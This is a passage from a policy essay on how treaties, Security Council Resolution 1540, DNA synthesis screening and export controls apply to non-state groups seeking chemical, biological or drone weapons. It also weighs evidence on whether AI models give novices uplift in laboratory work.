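The Chemical Weapons Convention bans its member states from developing, producing, acquiring, keeping or using chemical weapons. Article VII requires each state to prohibit anyone on its territory from doing what the Convention forbids the state to do, to back this with criminal penalties, and to apply the law to its own nationals abroad. In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 required every country to adopt similar laws.

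Before 1995, Japan had no law specifically against making sarin. Late in 1994 police found chemical traces of sarin near Aum's compound, and a newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day, but police still had not raided the compound when Aum attacked the subway. In April 1995 Japan's parliament passed two laws that made producing or possessing chemical weapons a crime, and in September the government ratified the Convention. An earlier law would have given the police a crime to investigate before the subway attack. It might not have been enough, since Aum had already committed several murders without being caught, and police were wary of raiding a registered religion.

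The Convention also controls materials. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and in a quantity that suits that use. Three lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for closer control, including warfare agents such as sarin and some of their ingredients. Member states must declare plants that handle these chemicals above set quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague can visit them. The Convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined it.

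These controls are better suited to finding a national arsenal than a cult's workshop. A group that needs a few kilograms can buy small amounts through a front company, as Aum did, and an inspector has no reason to visit an undeclared building. It is up to the seller and the local police to check customers' names and notice unusual orders.

### The Islamic State

The Islamic State made and used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, which had joined the Convention in 2009 and 2013. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found it responsible for attacks with sulfur mustard, a blistering agent, on the Syrian towns of Marea in 2015 and Umm Hawsh in 2016. In Iraq it also used chlorine, which is not on the Convention's lists because cities need it to purify water.

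Neither government could enforce its criminal law in territory that the group governed. The Islamic State had laboratories, industrial supplies and people with scientific training, and because it did not have to hide from the police, it avoided the secrecy that had hampered Aum. With police unable to act, the military did. In early 2016 American forces captured a man whom officials described as a leader of the group's chemical programme, and the military campaign took the territory itself.

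But the Convention probably limited the damage. After the Syrian government joined, international teams shipped some 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country. The last consignment left in June 2014, the month the Islamic State declared its caliphate. The government had not declared everything and went on using chemical weapons, but there was much less for a group to capture.

### Could AI have helped Aum's biologists?

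A group with trained chemists could make sarin in 1993, so AI makes more difference to groups without them, and more in biology than in chemistry. AI systems can now answer many difficult questions about laboratory work. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialties, though answering questions about a failed experiment is different from doing the experiment.

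Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the difference in a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory near Boston on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless and commonly used in laboratories. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

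The main test was whether people could grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did all three, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Share who succeed | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks, as the researchers assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
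| Growing cells only, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did better on some measures. It finished the cell task about six days sooner on average, and at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more of its members got that far. To combine these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model after seeing them. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore reduce the chance of success by about a quarter or more than double it, though they estimated an 85 per cent probability that it helps at least a little.

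Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Active Site, the team's organisation, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that when only 6 per cent succeed, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The result is decent evidence against the large effect that forecasters expected, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

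The trial is weaker still as a guide to late 2026, because the participants used models that are now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published. The older models were of little use probably in part because the novices lacked physical skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, presumably because it showed them what to do with their hands. But the models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences or materials, and the novices could not tell. An analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, likewise found frequent incorrect advice. Newer models can correct such errors more easily than they can teach physical skill, so the trial may understate how much current models help.

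Aum's biologists could not have entered the trial, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience. Someone with Endo's education would have asked better questions than the participants did and spotted more of the bad answers. An AI model could also have given Endo the patient expert advice he needed without alerting outside experts, and he might have learned early on that his material was harmless. The trial's participants, however, received a working laboratory and materials, which Aum had to build, buy or steal.

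Developers' own assessments put more weight on capable attackers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety report published in June 2026, said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Aum was closer to a well-resourced actor than to a Boston undergraduate. Outsiders cannot easily check a company's judgements of its own product, though Anthropic had little commercial reason to overstate the danger.

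Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the expected harm from terrorism into how often groups attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. They think AI-assisted planning will probably make attempts more frequent and more likely to succeed. They are less sure about damage, because AI can help plan an attack without removing major barriers to carrying it out. But they say the effect could be significantly larger than they estimate, especially for biological attacks.

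So the AI available in 2025 probably wouldn't have made Aum's biological programme succeed, and there is no good public evidence on whether today's AI would. The sensible response is to strengthen controls on the steps that depend least on an attacker's knowledge, especially obtaining the material.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Aum bypassed the culture collections. A modern group might try to do the same by ordering DNA, since companies make custom sequences and scientists have known for more than twenty years how to reconstruct viruses from DNA. Many of these companies therefore compare requested sequences with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence resembles one, they check who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it.

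For most of its history this screening has been voluntary. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, calls it largely an honour system in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may take business from competitors that screen, and an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

The United States has moved slowly towards mandatory screening of nucleic acid orders. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers who screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules, and the replacement came on 5 November 2026,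 fifteen months late.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new policy, which will apply in full from October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
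- verify who their customers are;
- report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new machines must run only jobs that verified software has approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

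These penalties work well on a university but do not deter a terrorist, who has no grant to lose. The policy affects him only if his supplier screens every customer, and no rule requires companies to screen those who pay with private money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article in Chinese, reports what several biosecurity experts told the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but warned that someone could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, which their makers may offer to buy back but do not have to. NIST has to write the standards and test the software without guaranteed funding.

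AI adds a technical gap, because software that screens for resemblance to known pathogens may miss a sequence that AI has redesigned to look different while keeping the same harmful function. Screening software will have to predict what a sequence does, which is harder, and keep improving as the design tools do.

Congress could close the largest legal gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules for DNA suppliers, regardless of who their customers are. Cotton's office lists several large DNA companies among the bill's supporters. The House of Representatives has its own bill, and neither has become law. In an open letter of June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping,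 according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The AI companies' motives are probably mixed, since rules on DNA suppliers put part of the burden of preventing AI-assisted attacks on another industry. But suppliers are better placed to carry some of that burden, because they can refuse to ship a physical product, while an AI developer cannot take back advice its model has already given.

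Other governments are at a similar stage or behind. In January 2026 the American advocacy group ARI (2026) reported that the European Commission had included screening in a biotechnology bill, and that Britain's government had said it would consider making screening compulsory. A Commission bill binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026) reports in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that New Zealand is taking steps too. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. That seems plausible for large exporters but less so for small suppliers that sell only in their own country.

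*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the targets that the funder Sentinel Bio has set for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, that each catches nine dangerous orders in ten, and that an attacker picks a supplier at random. Screening would then stop 72 per cent of such orders. If he tried three suppliers, he would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one order through, but a 98 per cent chance of being noticed by at least one supplier. Reporting may therefore do more good than refusal, provided that police act on the report faster than the Japanese police tested Aum's samples.

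The calculation fails if attackers know which suppliers do not screen, so Sentinel Bio wants companies and governments to limit what they disclose. This conflicts somewhat with letting lawmakers and rival companies check whether a supplier is complying. Giving the details only to NIST or a similar body may be the best compromise.

DNA screening would not have affected Aum's anthrax, because the group got its bacteria from a sympathiser. Gronvall points out that people can alter an existing organism without ordering a synthetic one, and she wants more money for vaccines and for hospitals' emergency preparations. These measures reduce the harm an attacker can do, whether the material came from a company, a laboratory or the soil.

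## Security Council Resolution 1540: making every state police non-state actors

A country that screens DNA orders cannot stop an attacker from ordering from another country. Most supply controls have this weakness, and a treaty fixes it only in the states that join. On 28 April 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540*, which orders every state, including those outside the relevant treaties, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

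The immediate cause of Resolution 1540 was a smuggling scandal. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped Pakistan build its nuclear bomb, ran a private network that sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts, and Malaysia had no export-control law against exporting them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was little help, because it does not require governments to punish private traffickers.

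### What the resolution requires

Resolution 1540 does not need the consent of armed groups, because all its duties fall on states. States did not have to sign it either, because every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Under Chapter VII, the Council can impose measures once it finds a threat to international peace. According to a legal briefing from the London institute Chatham House, the Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to be such a threat, and could therefore lay down binding rules.

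Paragraph 1 of the resolution bars states from supporting non-state actors that try to make, obtain, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Paragraph 2 requires states to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, attempt them, help with them or finance them. Paragraph 3 requires states to account for and guard dangerous materials, police their borders, and control exports, including how shipments are financed and transported and who ultimately uses them.

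The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This covers a trading company or a lone scientist as well as al-Qaeda. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that the resolution does not rely on any definition of "terrorist". Governments have argued for decades about what that word means, and the Council avoided the argument by specifying forbidden acts and items.

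A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors the resolution. It has a small group of experts, collects national reports, and matches states that need help with states that offer it. It cannot impose sanctions. The Council first set it up for two years and has repeatedly renewed it, most recently in 2022 for ten years.

### Terrorist finance, hijackers and hackers

The Council had used the same method once before. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, also under Chapter VII. That resolution requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and bring them to justice.

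Several of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which only four states had ratified by the day of the attacks. It is one of the "suppression conventions", a series of treaties that began in 1970 with one on aircraft hijacking. Each describes a crime, such as taking hostages or bombing public places, and requires its members to punish it. A member that finds a suspect on its territory must prosecute or extradite him. These treaties allow police to act against attackers who have not agreed to any treaty, but they bind only the states that have joined.

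The Lockerbie case shows how a Chapter VII resolution can override such a treaty. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an airliner over the Scottish town, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two Libyan suspects. Libya refused, relying on a 1971 suppression convention that let it try them itself. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. The ICJ declined to protect Libya, because its duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty. Libya delivered the men for trial in 1999.

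The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, extends the suppression method to computer crime. Members must criminalise breaking into computer systems, help each other collect electronic evidence, and prosecute any of their citizens whom they refuse to extradite because of nationality. The convention comes into force only after 40 states have ratified it. The UN's convention on organised crime also needed 40 ratifications, and it came into force nearly three years after opening for signature. At that pace, the cybercrime convention would come into force in 2028.

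The UN Convention against Cybercrime would cover some misuse of AI, because members must punish people who make or supply programs mainly intended for computer crime. A gang that retrained a model to break into hospital computers might fall under this rule, but the company that published the original model would not. Human rights groups oppose the convention because it lets governments request evidence about any crime that carries a sentence of four years or more, which in some countries includes criticising the government.

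### Twenty-two years of reports

The committee asked states to report by October 2004 on what they had done. According to the International Peace Institute (2012), 59 of 192 met the deadline. By April 2011, 168 had reported, and most of the other 24 were African. What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a preview of a Council meeting, says that 185 of 193 members had reported by March 2026.

Reporting has therefore risen from 31 to 96 per cent, but a report shows only that a government has described its laws. A parliament can ban private nuclear weapons in a single sentence, but export controls need lists of goods, licensing offices and trained customs officers. In South-East Asia, where Khan's parts came from, six of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN have passed export-control laws, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office.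 Malaysia, one of the six, passed its law in 2010.

The committee finished its latest comprehensive review in 2022, and the Council again described full implementation as a long-term task. Since then the committee has published its first guide to export controls, which is voluntary, and 157 states have named an official as a point of contact. In December 2025 the committee held its first training course for those officials in Latin America and the Caribbean since 2016.

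In March 2026 the committee had no chair, because Council members were still bargaining over who would lead which committee, and three of its nine expert posts were vacant. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. The experts' proposals go ahead only if no member objects, and the United States complained in November 2025 that one member's opposition had kept the experts from regional meetings. The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027.

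### Can fifteen states legislate for the world?

Pakistan voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Munir Akram, told the Council that fifteen states were not a representative body and "could not legislate for the world". India, which was not on the Council, worried that the Council was taking over the role of the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. Both had some reason to complain, because officially only Council members could negotiate the text, although other governments saw early drafts and could comment. Datan describes the result as a code of conduct that the five permanent members could agree on. All five have nuclear weapons, which the resolution does not require them to give up.

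Defenders can reply that the Council legislated only in outline. States write their own laws "in accordance with their national procedures", and paragraph 5 protects their existing rights and duties under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. A treaty would also have left gaps where Khan's customers and suppliers operated. Jennifer MacNaughtan, a British diplomat, told the Council in March 2026 that the resolution is still the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind (MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*). This is a good defence of what the resolution achieves, but it does not make the Council representative, and governments that feel they had no say are less likely to spend money on enforcement.

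Resolution 1540 is also weakly enforced. The Council could in principle use its Chapter VII powers against a state that ignored the resolution, but it has never imposed sanctions merely because a state failed to pass the required laws. One possible alternative is the approach of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and terrorist finance. It inspects countries' laws and publishes a "grey list" of those with serious weaknesses, which banks then treat as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. No comparable list exists for Resolution 1540, so a government that neglects its export controls usually faces no similar loss.

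The hardest problem is capacity, because the resolution imposes the same duties on Germany and on a state whose government barely controls its capital. The UN's counter-terrorism office has been an official provider of assistance under the resolution since 2019 (UNOCT (2025)). In February 2026 India trained more than 20 officials from nine countries in Asia and Africa, and in March Uganda hosted a course on stopping illicit chemical transfers in places affected by conflict. But training customs officers does not help where a government has lost control of the territory. The Islamic State made mustard gas in Iraq and Syria while Resolution 1540 bound both states.

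It is difficult to judge how much the resolution has achieved, because no armed group had obtained a nuclear weapon before it was adopted in 2004 and none has since. The best evidence of its effect is the new laws, such as Malaysia's, which let police arrest a supplier before the goods leave the country.

### Who wants a version for AI

Several scholars think the resolution needs an update. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that it does not account for AI, which is intangible and has both civilian and military uses. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes expanding it to cover AI's influence on the development and misuse of weapons of mass destruction. The peace research institute SIPRI also describes the risk that some civilian AI models could help malicious actors learn how to make and use prohibited weapons.

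UN officials have issued warnings that do not go as far. In June 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference that AI, digital platforms and unmanned weapons had "supercharged" terrorists' ability to recruit, raise money and plan attacks (IANS's *AI, digital platforms super-charging terrorist capabilities* (2026)). Natalia Gherman, who heads the staff of the committee that monitors Resolution 1373, told the Council on 11 September that terrorist groups were using new technologies to plan attacks and gather intelligence, as well as for propaganda (Xinhua's *Terrorism becomes more fragmented and diffuse* (2026)).

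In November Alexander Zuev, the acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office, told the Russian news agency TASS that the office had warned in 2021 about terrorist uses of AI, which then got too little international attention. He called for measures to reduce the risks and pointed to two new bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July, and a scientific panel on AI. Neither body can bind a state. None of the three officials proposed a Chapter VII resolution in these remarks. Four countries have also made a joint statement on AI in the Council, but Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes it as opening the subject for discussion without making any claim about who should govern AI.

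### What an AI resolution would have to specify

Resolution 1540 already applies to some uses of AI. A person who uses a model to help make a nerve agent for an attack breaks the laws that paragraph 2 requires states to adopt, and a government that gives a terrorist group such a model for that purpose breaches paragraph 1. The resolution does not cover attacks on computer networks, however destructive.

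A new resolution on AI would first have to define the prohibited item. In 2004 the Council could refer to lists that treaties and export-control groups had already drawn up. No such agreed list exists for AI, and each way of writing one has drawbacks.

Governments could list models by the amount of computation used to train them. In January 2025 the US government added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its export-control list, leaving out open-weight models. The next administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Such thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Governments could instead list models by what they can do, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. This would track the danger more closely, but governments would have to agree on the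 test, and the result would depend on how hard the testers tried. The easiest rule to write would ban certain conduct, such as using AI to prepare a mass-casualty attack, whatever the model.

Most leading AI developers are private companies, so they are non-state actors under the resolution's 2004 definition unless they act under a state's lawful authority. A ban on non-state actors "developing" dangerous AI would therefore apply to them too. Governments would need licences or something similar to separate lawful developers from the rest, as they do for companies that handle dangerous chemicals.

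| Resolution 1540 | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No state support for groups seeking the weapons | No state supplies armed groups with models, computing power or training for attacks | A sponsor can deny its role |
| Criminal laws against making or possessing the weapons | Criminal laws against preparing attacks with AI and against stealing model weights | Possessing a general-purpose model cannot be a crime |
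| Secure and account for materials | Developers protect the weights of dangerous models and report thefts | Nobody can secure a model that is already public |
| Export controls and checks on final users | Cloud providers verify large customers, keep records and cut off attackers | A small attack may need little rented computing |
| National reports to a committee | National reports, plus confidential reports of thefts and attacks | Companies and intelligence agencies prefer to keep these secret |

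Freight companies already do screening similar to what cloud providers would have to do under the resolution. In March 2026 the logistics company DHL told the committee's experts that it screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and EU sanctions lists, according to UNODA. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers train large models. Screening by name would catch only people a government has already listed, so providers would also have to look for suspicious use, which raises harder questions about privacy.

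### Likely vetoes

The five permanent members supported Resolution 1540 because it kept nuclear weapons from non-state actors and did not restrict their own arsenals. An AI resolution could offer them a similar bargain, since none of them wants terrorists to have powerful models and all could continue their own military programmes.

The permanent members' interests diverge over the duties on companies. Britain and France have not used the veto since 1989, so a veto is most likely to come from the United States, China or Russia. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and Beijing would probably resist limits on releasing them. It would probably also bargain over the text,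 as it did in 2004 when it got the drafters to remove a reference to an American-led scheme for intercepting weapons shipments. Russia's position on the 1540 experts suggests that it would oppose an AI body with any independence.

A resolution that only required criminal laws and offered technical help might avoid all three vetoes. It would let police in more countries arrest someone preparing an attack with AI, but it would not stop that person from getting the model.

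### Uranium and model files

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on the physical side. Highly enriched uranium is scarce, expensive to make and can be weighed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. An inspector who finds a kilogram missing knows that something is wrong, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so its developer may never notice the theft. At one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy.

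Suppose a buyer needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, smugglers send it in five shipments of 5 kilograms, and police have an even chance of intercepting each one. All five arrive only (1/2)⁵ of the time, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose five people each try to send the buyer the same model file, with the same chance of interception. He needs only one copy, so he gets it 1 − (1/2)⁵ of the time, or about 97 per cent, and can then copy it. Under Resolution 1540, most states can be expected to police only imperfectly. Imperfect policing therefore gives reasonable protection against a group that wants uranium but almost none against one that wants a model file.

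The Khan network also traded in files. In 2008 the Swiss government disclosed that it had destroyed documents, including nuclear weapon designs, seized from a family of Swiss engineers who had worked with Khan. The following year, prosecutors were found to still have copies, and nobody knows who else has them. The leak has apparently not produced a terrorist bomb, partly because anyone with the designs still needs the uranium.

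A model file is more like those designs than like uranium, except that it can also answer questions about them. An attacker who wants a biological weapon still needs biological material, and Resolution 1540 may be more useful than a new resolution for controlling that material. Its definition of "related materials" includes anything on the lists of multilateral export-control arrangements. One of these, the Australia Group, lists genetic material from dangerous pathogens and some machines that make DNA. One can therefore reasonably argue that states already have a duty to control these items, and that screening DNA orders is one way to do it. The committee could encourage this reading in its 2027 review without a vote on AI, though Russia and every other member would have to agree.

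Even full compliance with Resolution 1540 would do nothing about cyberattacks, because they involve no material for a state to seize.

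## Armed drones: a military technology that has already spread to armed groups

Resolution 1540 covers unmanned aircraft only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It does not cover a shop-bought drone with a grenade attached, and armed groups have flown such drones for about ten years. Customs officers can seize drones, as they can uranium, but many drones cost less than a laptop, and the software that steers them is as easy to copy as an AI model file. Drones are therefore good evidence of how armed groups adopt a military technology that shops also sell to the public.

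### From Mosul to Michoacán

Hezbollah flew an Iranian-made reconnaissance drone over northern Israel in 2004, and for the next decade most groups with military drones had the support of a friendly government. The Islamic State, which had no such support, bought hobby camera drones, added a release mechanism and dropped grenades from them. In October 2016 a drone that Kurdish fighters had recovered near Mosul exploded and killed two of them. In the battle for the city, Iraqi troops once faced about 70 drones within 24 hours, according to the American general Raymond Thomas.

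The Houthis built a longer-range force with Iranian help. In January 2022 they attacked Abu Dhabi, more than 1,000 kilometres away, with drones and missiles, and killed three people. Hezbollah has combined Iranian supply with its own engineering. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations* (Siboni and Tsipsis, 2025) reports that Hezbollah members have taken captured drones apart to learn how to improve their own. In October 2024 a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at an Israeli base south of Haifa.

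Daily Maverick (2025) reports that African groups started using armed drones later and learned from the war in Ukraine. The most active are JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, and the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist movement in northern Mali. Groups also teach one another. The Houthis are working with al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch to develop their drones, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes.

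Criminal groups have also adopted armed drones. In Mexico, the Jalisco New Generation Cartel has a unit of drone operators that scouts and attacks rival gangs in Michoacán and Jalisco, according to the risk consultancy Solace Global Risk's report *Rise in Drone Warfare by Non State Actors in 2025* (2025). In Colombia, almost all the major armed groups were believed to have armed drones by 2025.

### What the counts measure

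*What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, has the broadest count of groups. ACLED codes violent events from news reports, local partners and other sources. It found that 469 non-state armed groups had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The total includes militias and gangs that may have flown a single drone, which may be why *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, has a much lower figure of just over 65 groups known to possess drones.

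ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential, but its own numbers suggest that fewer new groups are now starting. If the other 411 groups all began in the four years before 2025, about 100 started each year on average, well above the 58 in 2025. The comparison is rough, because some may have begun earlier. Attacks, however, have clearly increased in the places with yearly figures:

| What the count covers | Period | Number | Who counted |
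|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone use by non-state actors worldwide | 2016–2020 | 440 cases | Researchers cited by Tran |
| Drone attacks in Colombia | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 1, 38, 149 | ACLED |
| Drone attacks in Colombia | 2023, 2024, 2025 | 0, 61, 333 | Defence ministry |
| Insurgent drone attacks in Africa | 2025 | Nearly 60, almost triple the 2024 figure | Analysts cited by ADF Magazine |
| JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali | Since 2023 | At least 69 | ACLED |

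The Colombian figures come from The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). ACLED normally counts attacks by the same group in the same place on the same day as one event, and it relies on published reports, while the ministry gets reports from its own soldiers. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two series. Both rise steeply. The figure for JNIM comes from Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*.

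Regional comparisons are less reliable. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 90 per cent of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa in its introduction. In the same article, Richard Horsey, who advises the International Crisis Group on Myanmar, calls Myanmar the most active drone theatre after Ukraine. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the percentage rests on older data or misses many small attacks in Myanmar.

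### Drones from governments and drones from shops

UN investigators reported in January 2018 that Iran had failed to keep Iranian-made missiles and drones from reaching the Houthis. This broke an arms embargo that the Security Council had imposed under Chapter VII in 2015. Iran denied supplying the weapons, and in February Russia vetoed a resolution that would have expressed concern about the finding. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, get drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to an ACLED analysis in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The Emirates deny arming the group.

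A treaty can address this kind of supply because the sponsor is a state. Iran had consented to the UN Charter, and investigators could trace the parts, so the Houthi embargo met most of the conditions that make a treaty effective. But it lacked a penalty, and the Russian veto made one less likely.

A treaty has much less effect on a faction that buys a hobby drone and fits it with a home-made bomb, because no government has supplied a weapon. The seller may be a foreign shop that thought the buyer was a photographer. Many groups fall somewhere between this case and that of a group armed by a government. The Houthis build drones to Iranian designs, using imported engines and commercial electronics. If Iran stopped helping, they would keep their workshops and trained engineers but would probably struggle to replace parts for their longest-range drones.

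### What AI adds to a drone

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by watching live video sent by radio from its camera. The other side can jam the radio link, and hills or buildings often block it as the drone descends. AI software on a small onboard computer can follow a target the pilot has chosen and steer towards it after the link fails. A vision program trained on labelled pictures can also help an inexperienced pilot find a target by marking likely vehicles or people in the video. Other software can divide an area or a list of targets among several drones, so that one person can run them all.

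Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the guidance cuts the number of drones needed for each hit from about seven to fewer than two. Armed groups would not necessarily do as well as Ukraine's drone industry. They can also defeat jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and the commands. Horsey and colleagues report such cables in Myanmar's war, along with thermal cameras, and neither needs AI.

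Claims that armed groups already use AI guidance are stronger than the evidence for them. Tran writes that drug cartels have adopted "AI-enabled drones", but her example is a $5,000 cargo drone that carries about 35 pounds and does not require AI. She describes drones that identify border agents on their own as a future possibility. Siboni and Tsipsis likewise treat drone swarms and AI targeting as a growing risk. The UN human rights office warned before a conference in November 2026 that autonomous weapons "could become" more accessible to armed groups and criminals, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

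Armed groups can certainly get a much simpler form of AI. Many camera drones on sale can automatically follow a moving person or car, a feature meant for people filming themselves. A group that buys one gets software that can track a target, though not attack it.

The best-known report of autonomous weapons in a civil war came from a UN panel on Libya, which wrote in 2021 that forces allied with the recognised government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had chosen and killed someone by itself. Investigators would face the same uncertainty after an armed group's attack, so a group could start using autonomous weapons well before outsiders could prove it.

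### Export controls written for missiles

Two export-control arrangements cover drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987 and has 35 member states. Its strictest rules apply to aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, while a hobby drone carries perhaps one kilogram for a few kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members, lists drones that can fly out of the pilot's sight for an hour or more, and some that can fly for half an hour if they can take off in strong gusts. Many consumer models fall just outside the Wassenaar limits.

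Both arrangements are voluntary, and China, which makes most of the world's consumer drones, belongs to neither. Since 2023 it has required export licences for some drones, engines, thermal cameras and radio equipment. Since September 2024 it has also banned exports of unlisted civilian drones, but only if the exporter knows that the buyer wants them for terrorism or military use, so a seller can easily comply by not asking.

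Resolution 1373 goes further on paper, because it orders every state to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, but a camera drone is not a weapon when a shop sells it. DIIS argues that global regulation has failed to deal with civilian drones, and the Colombian figures seem to support this.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

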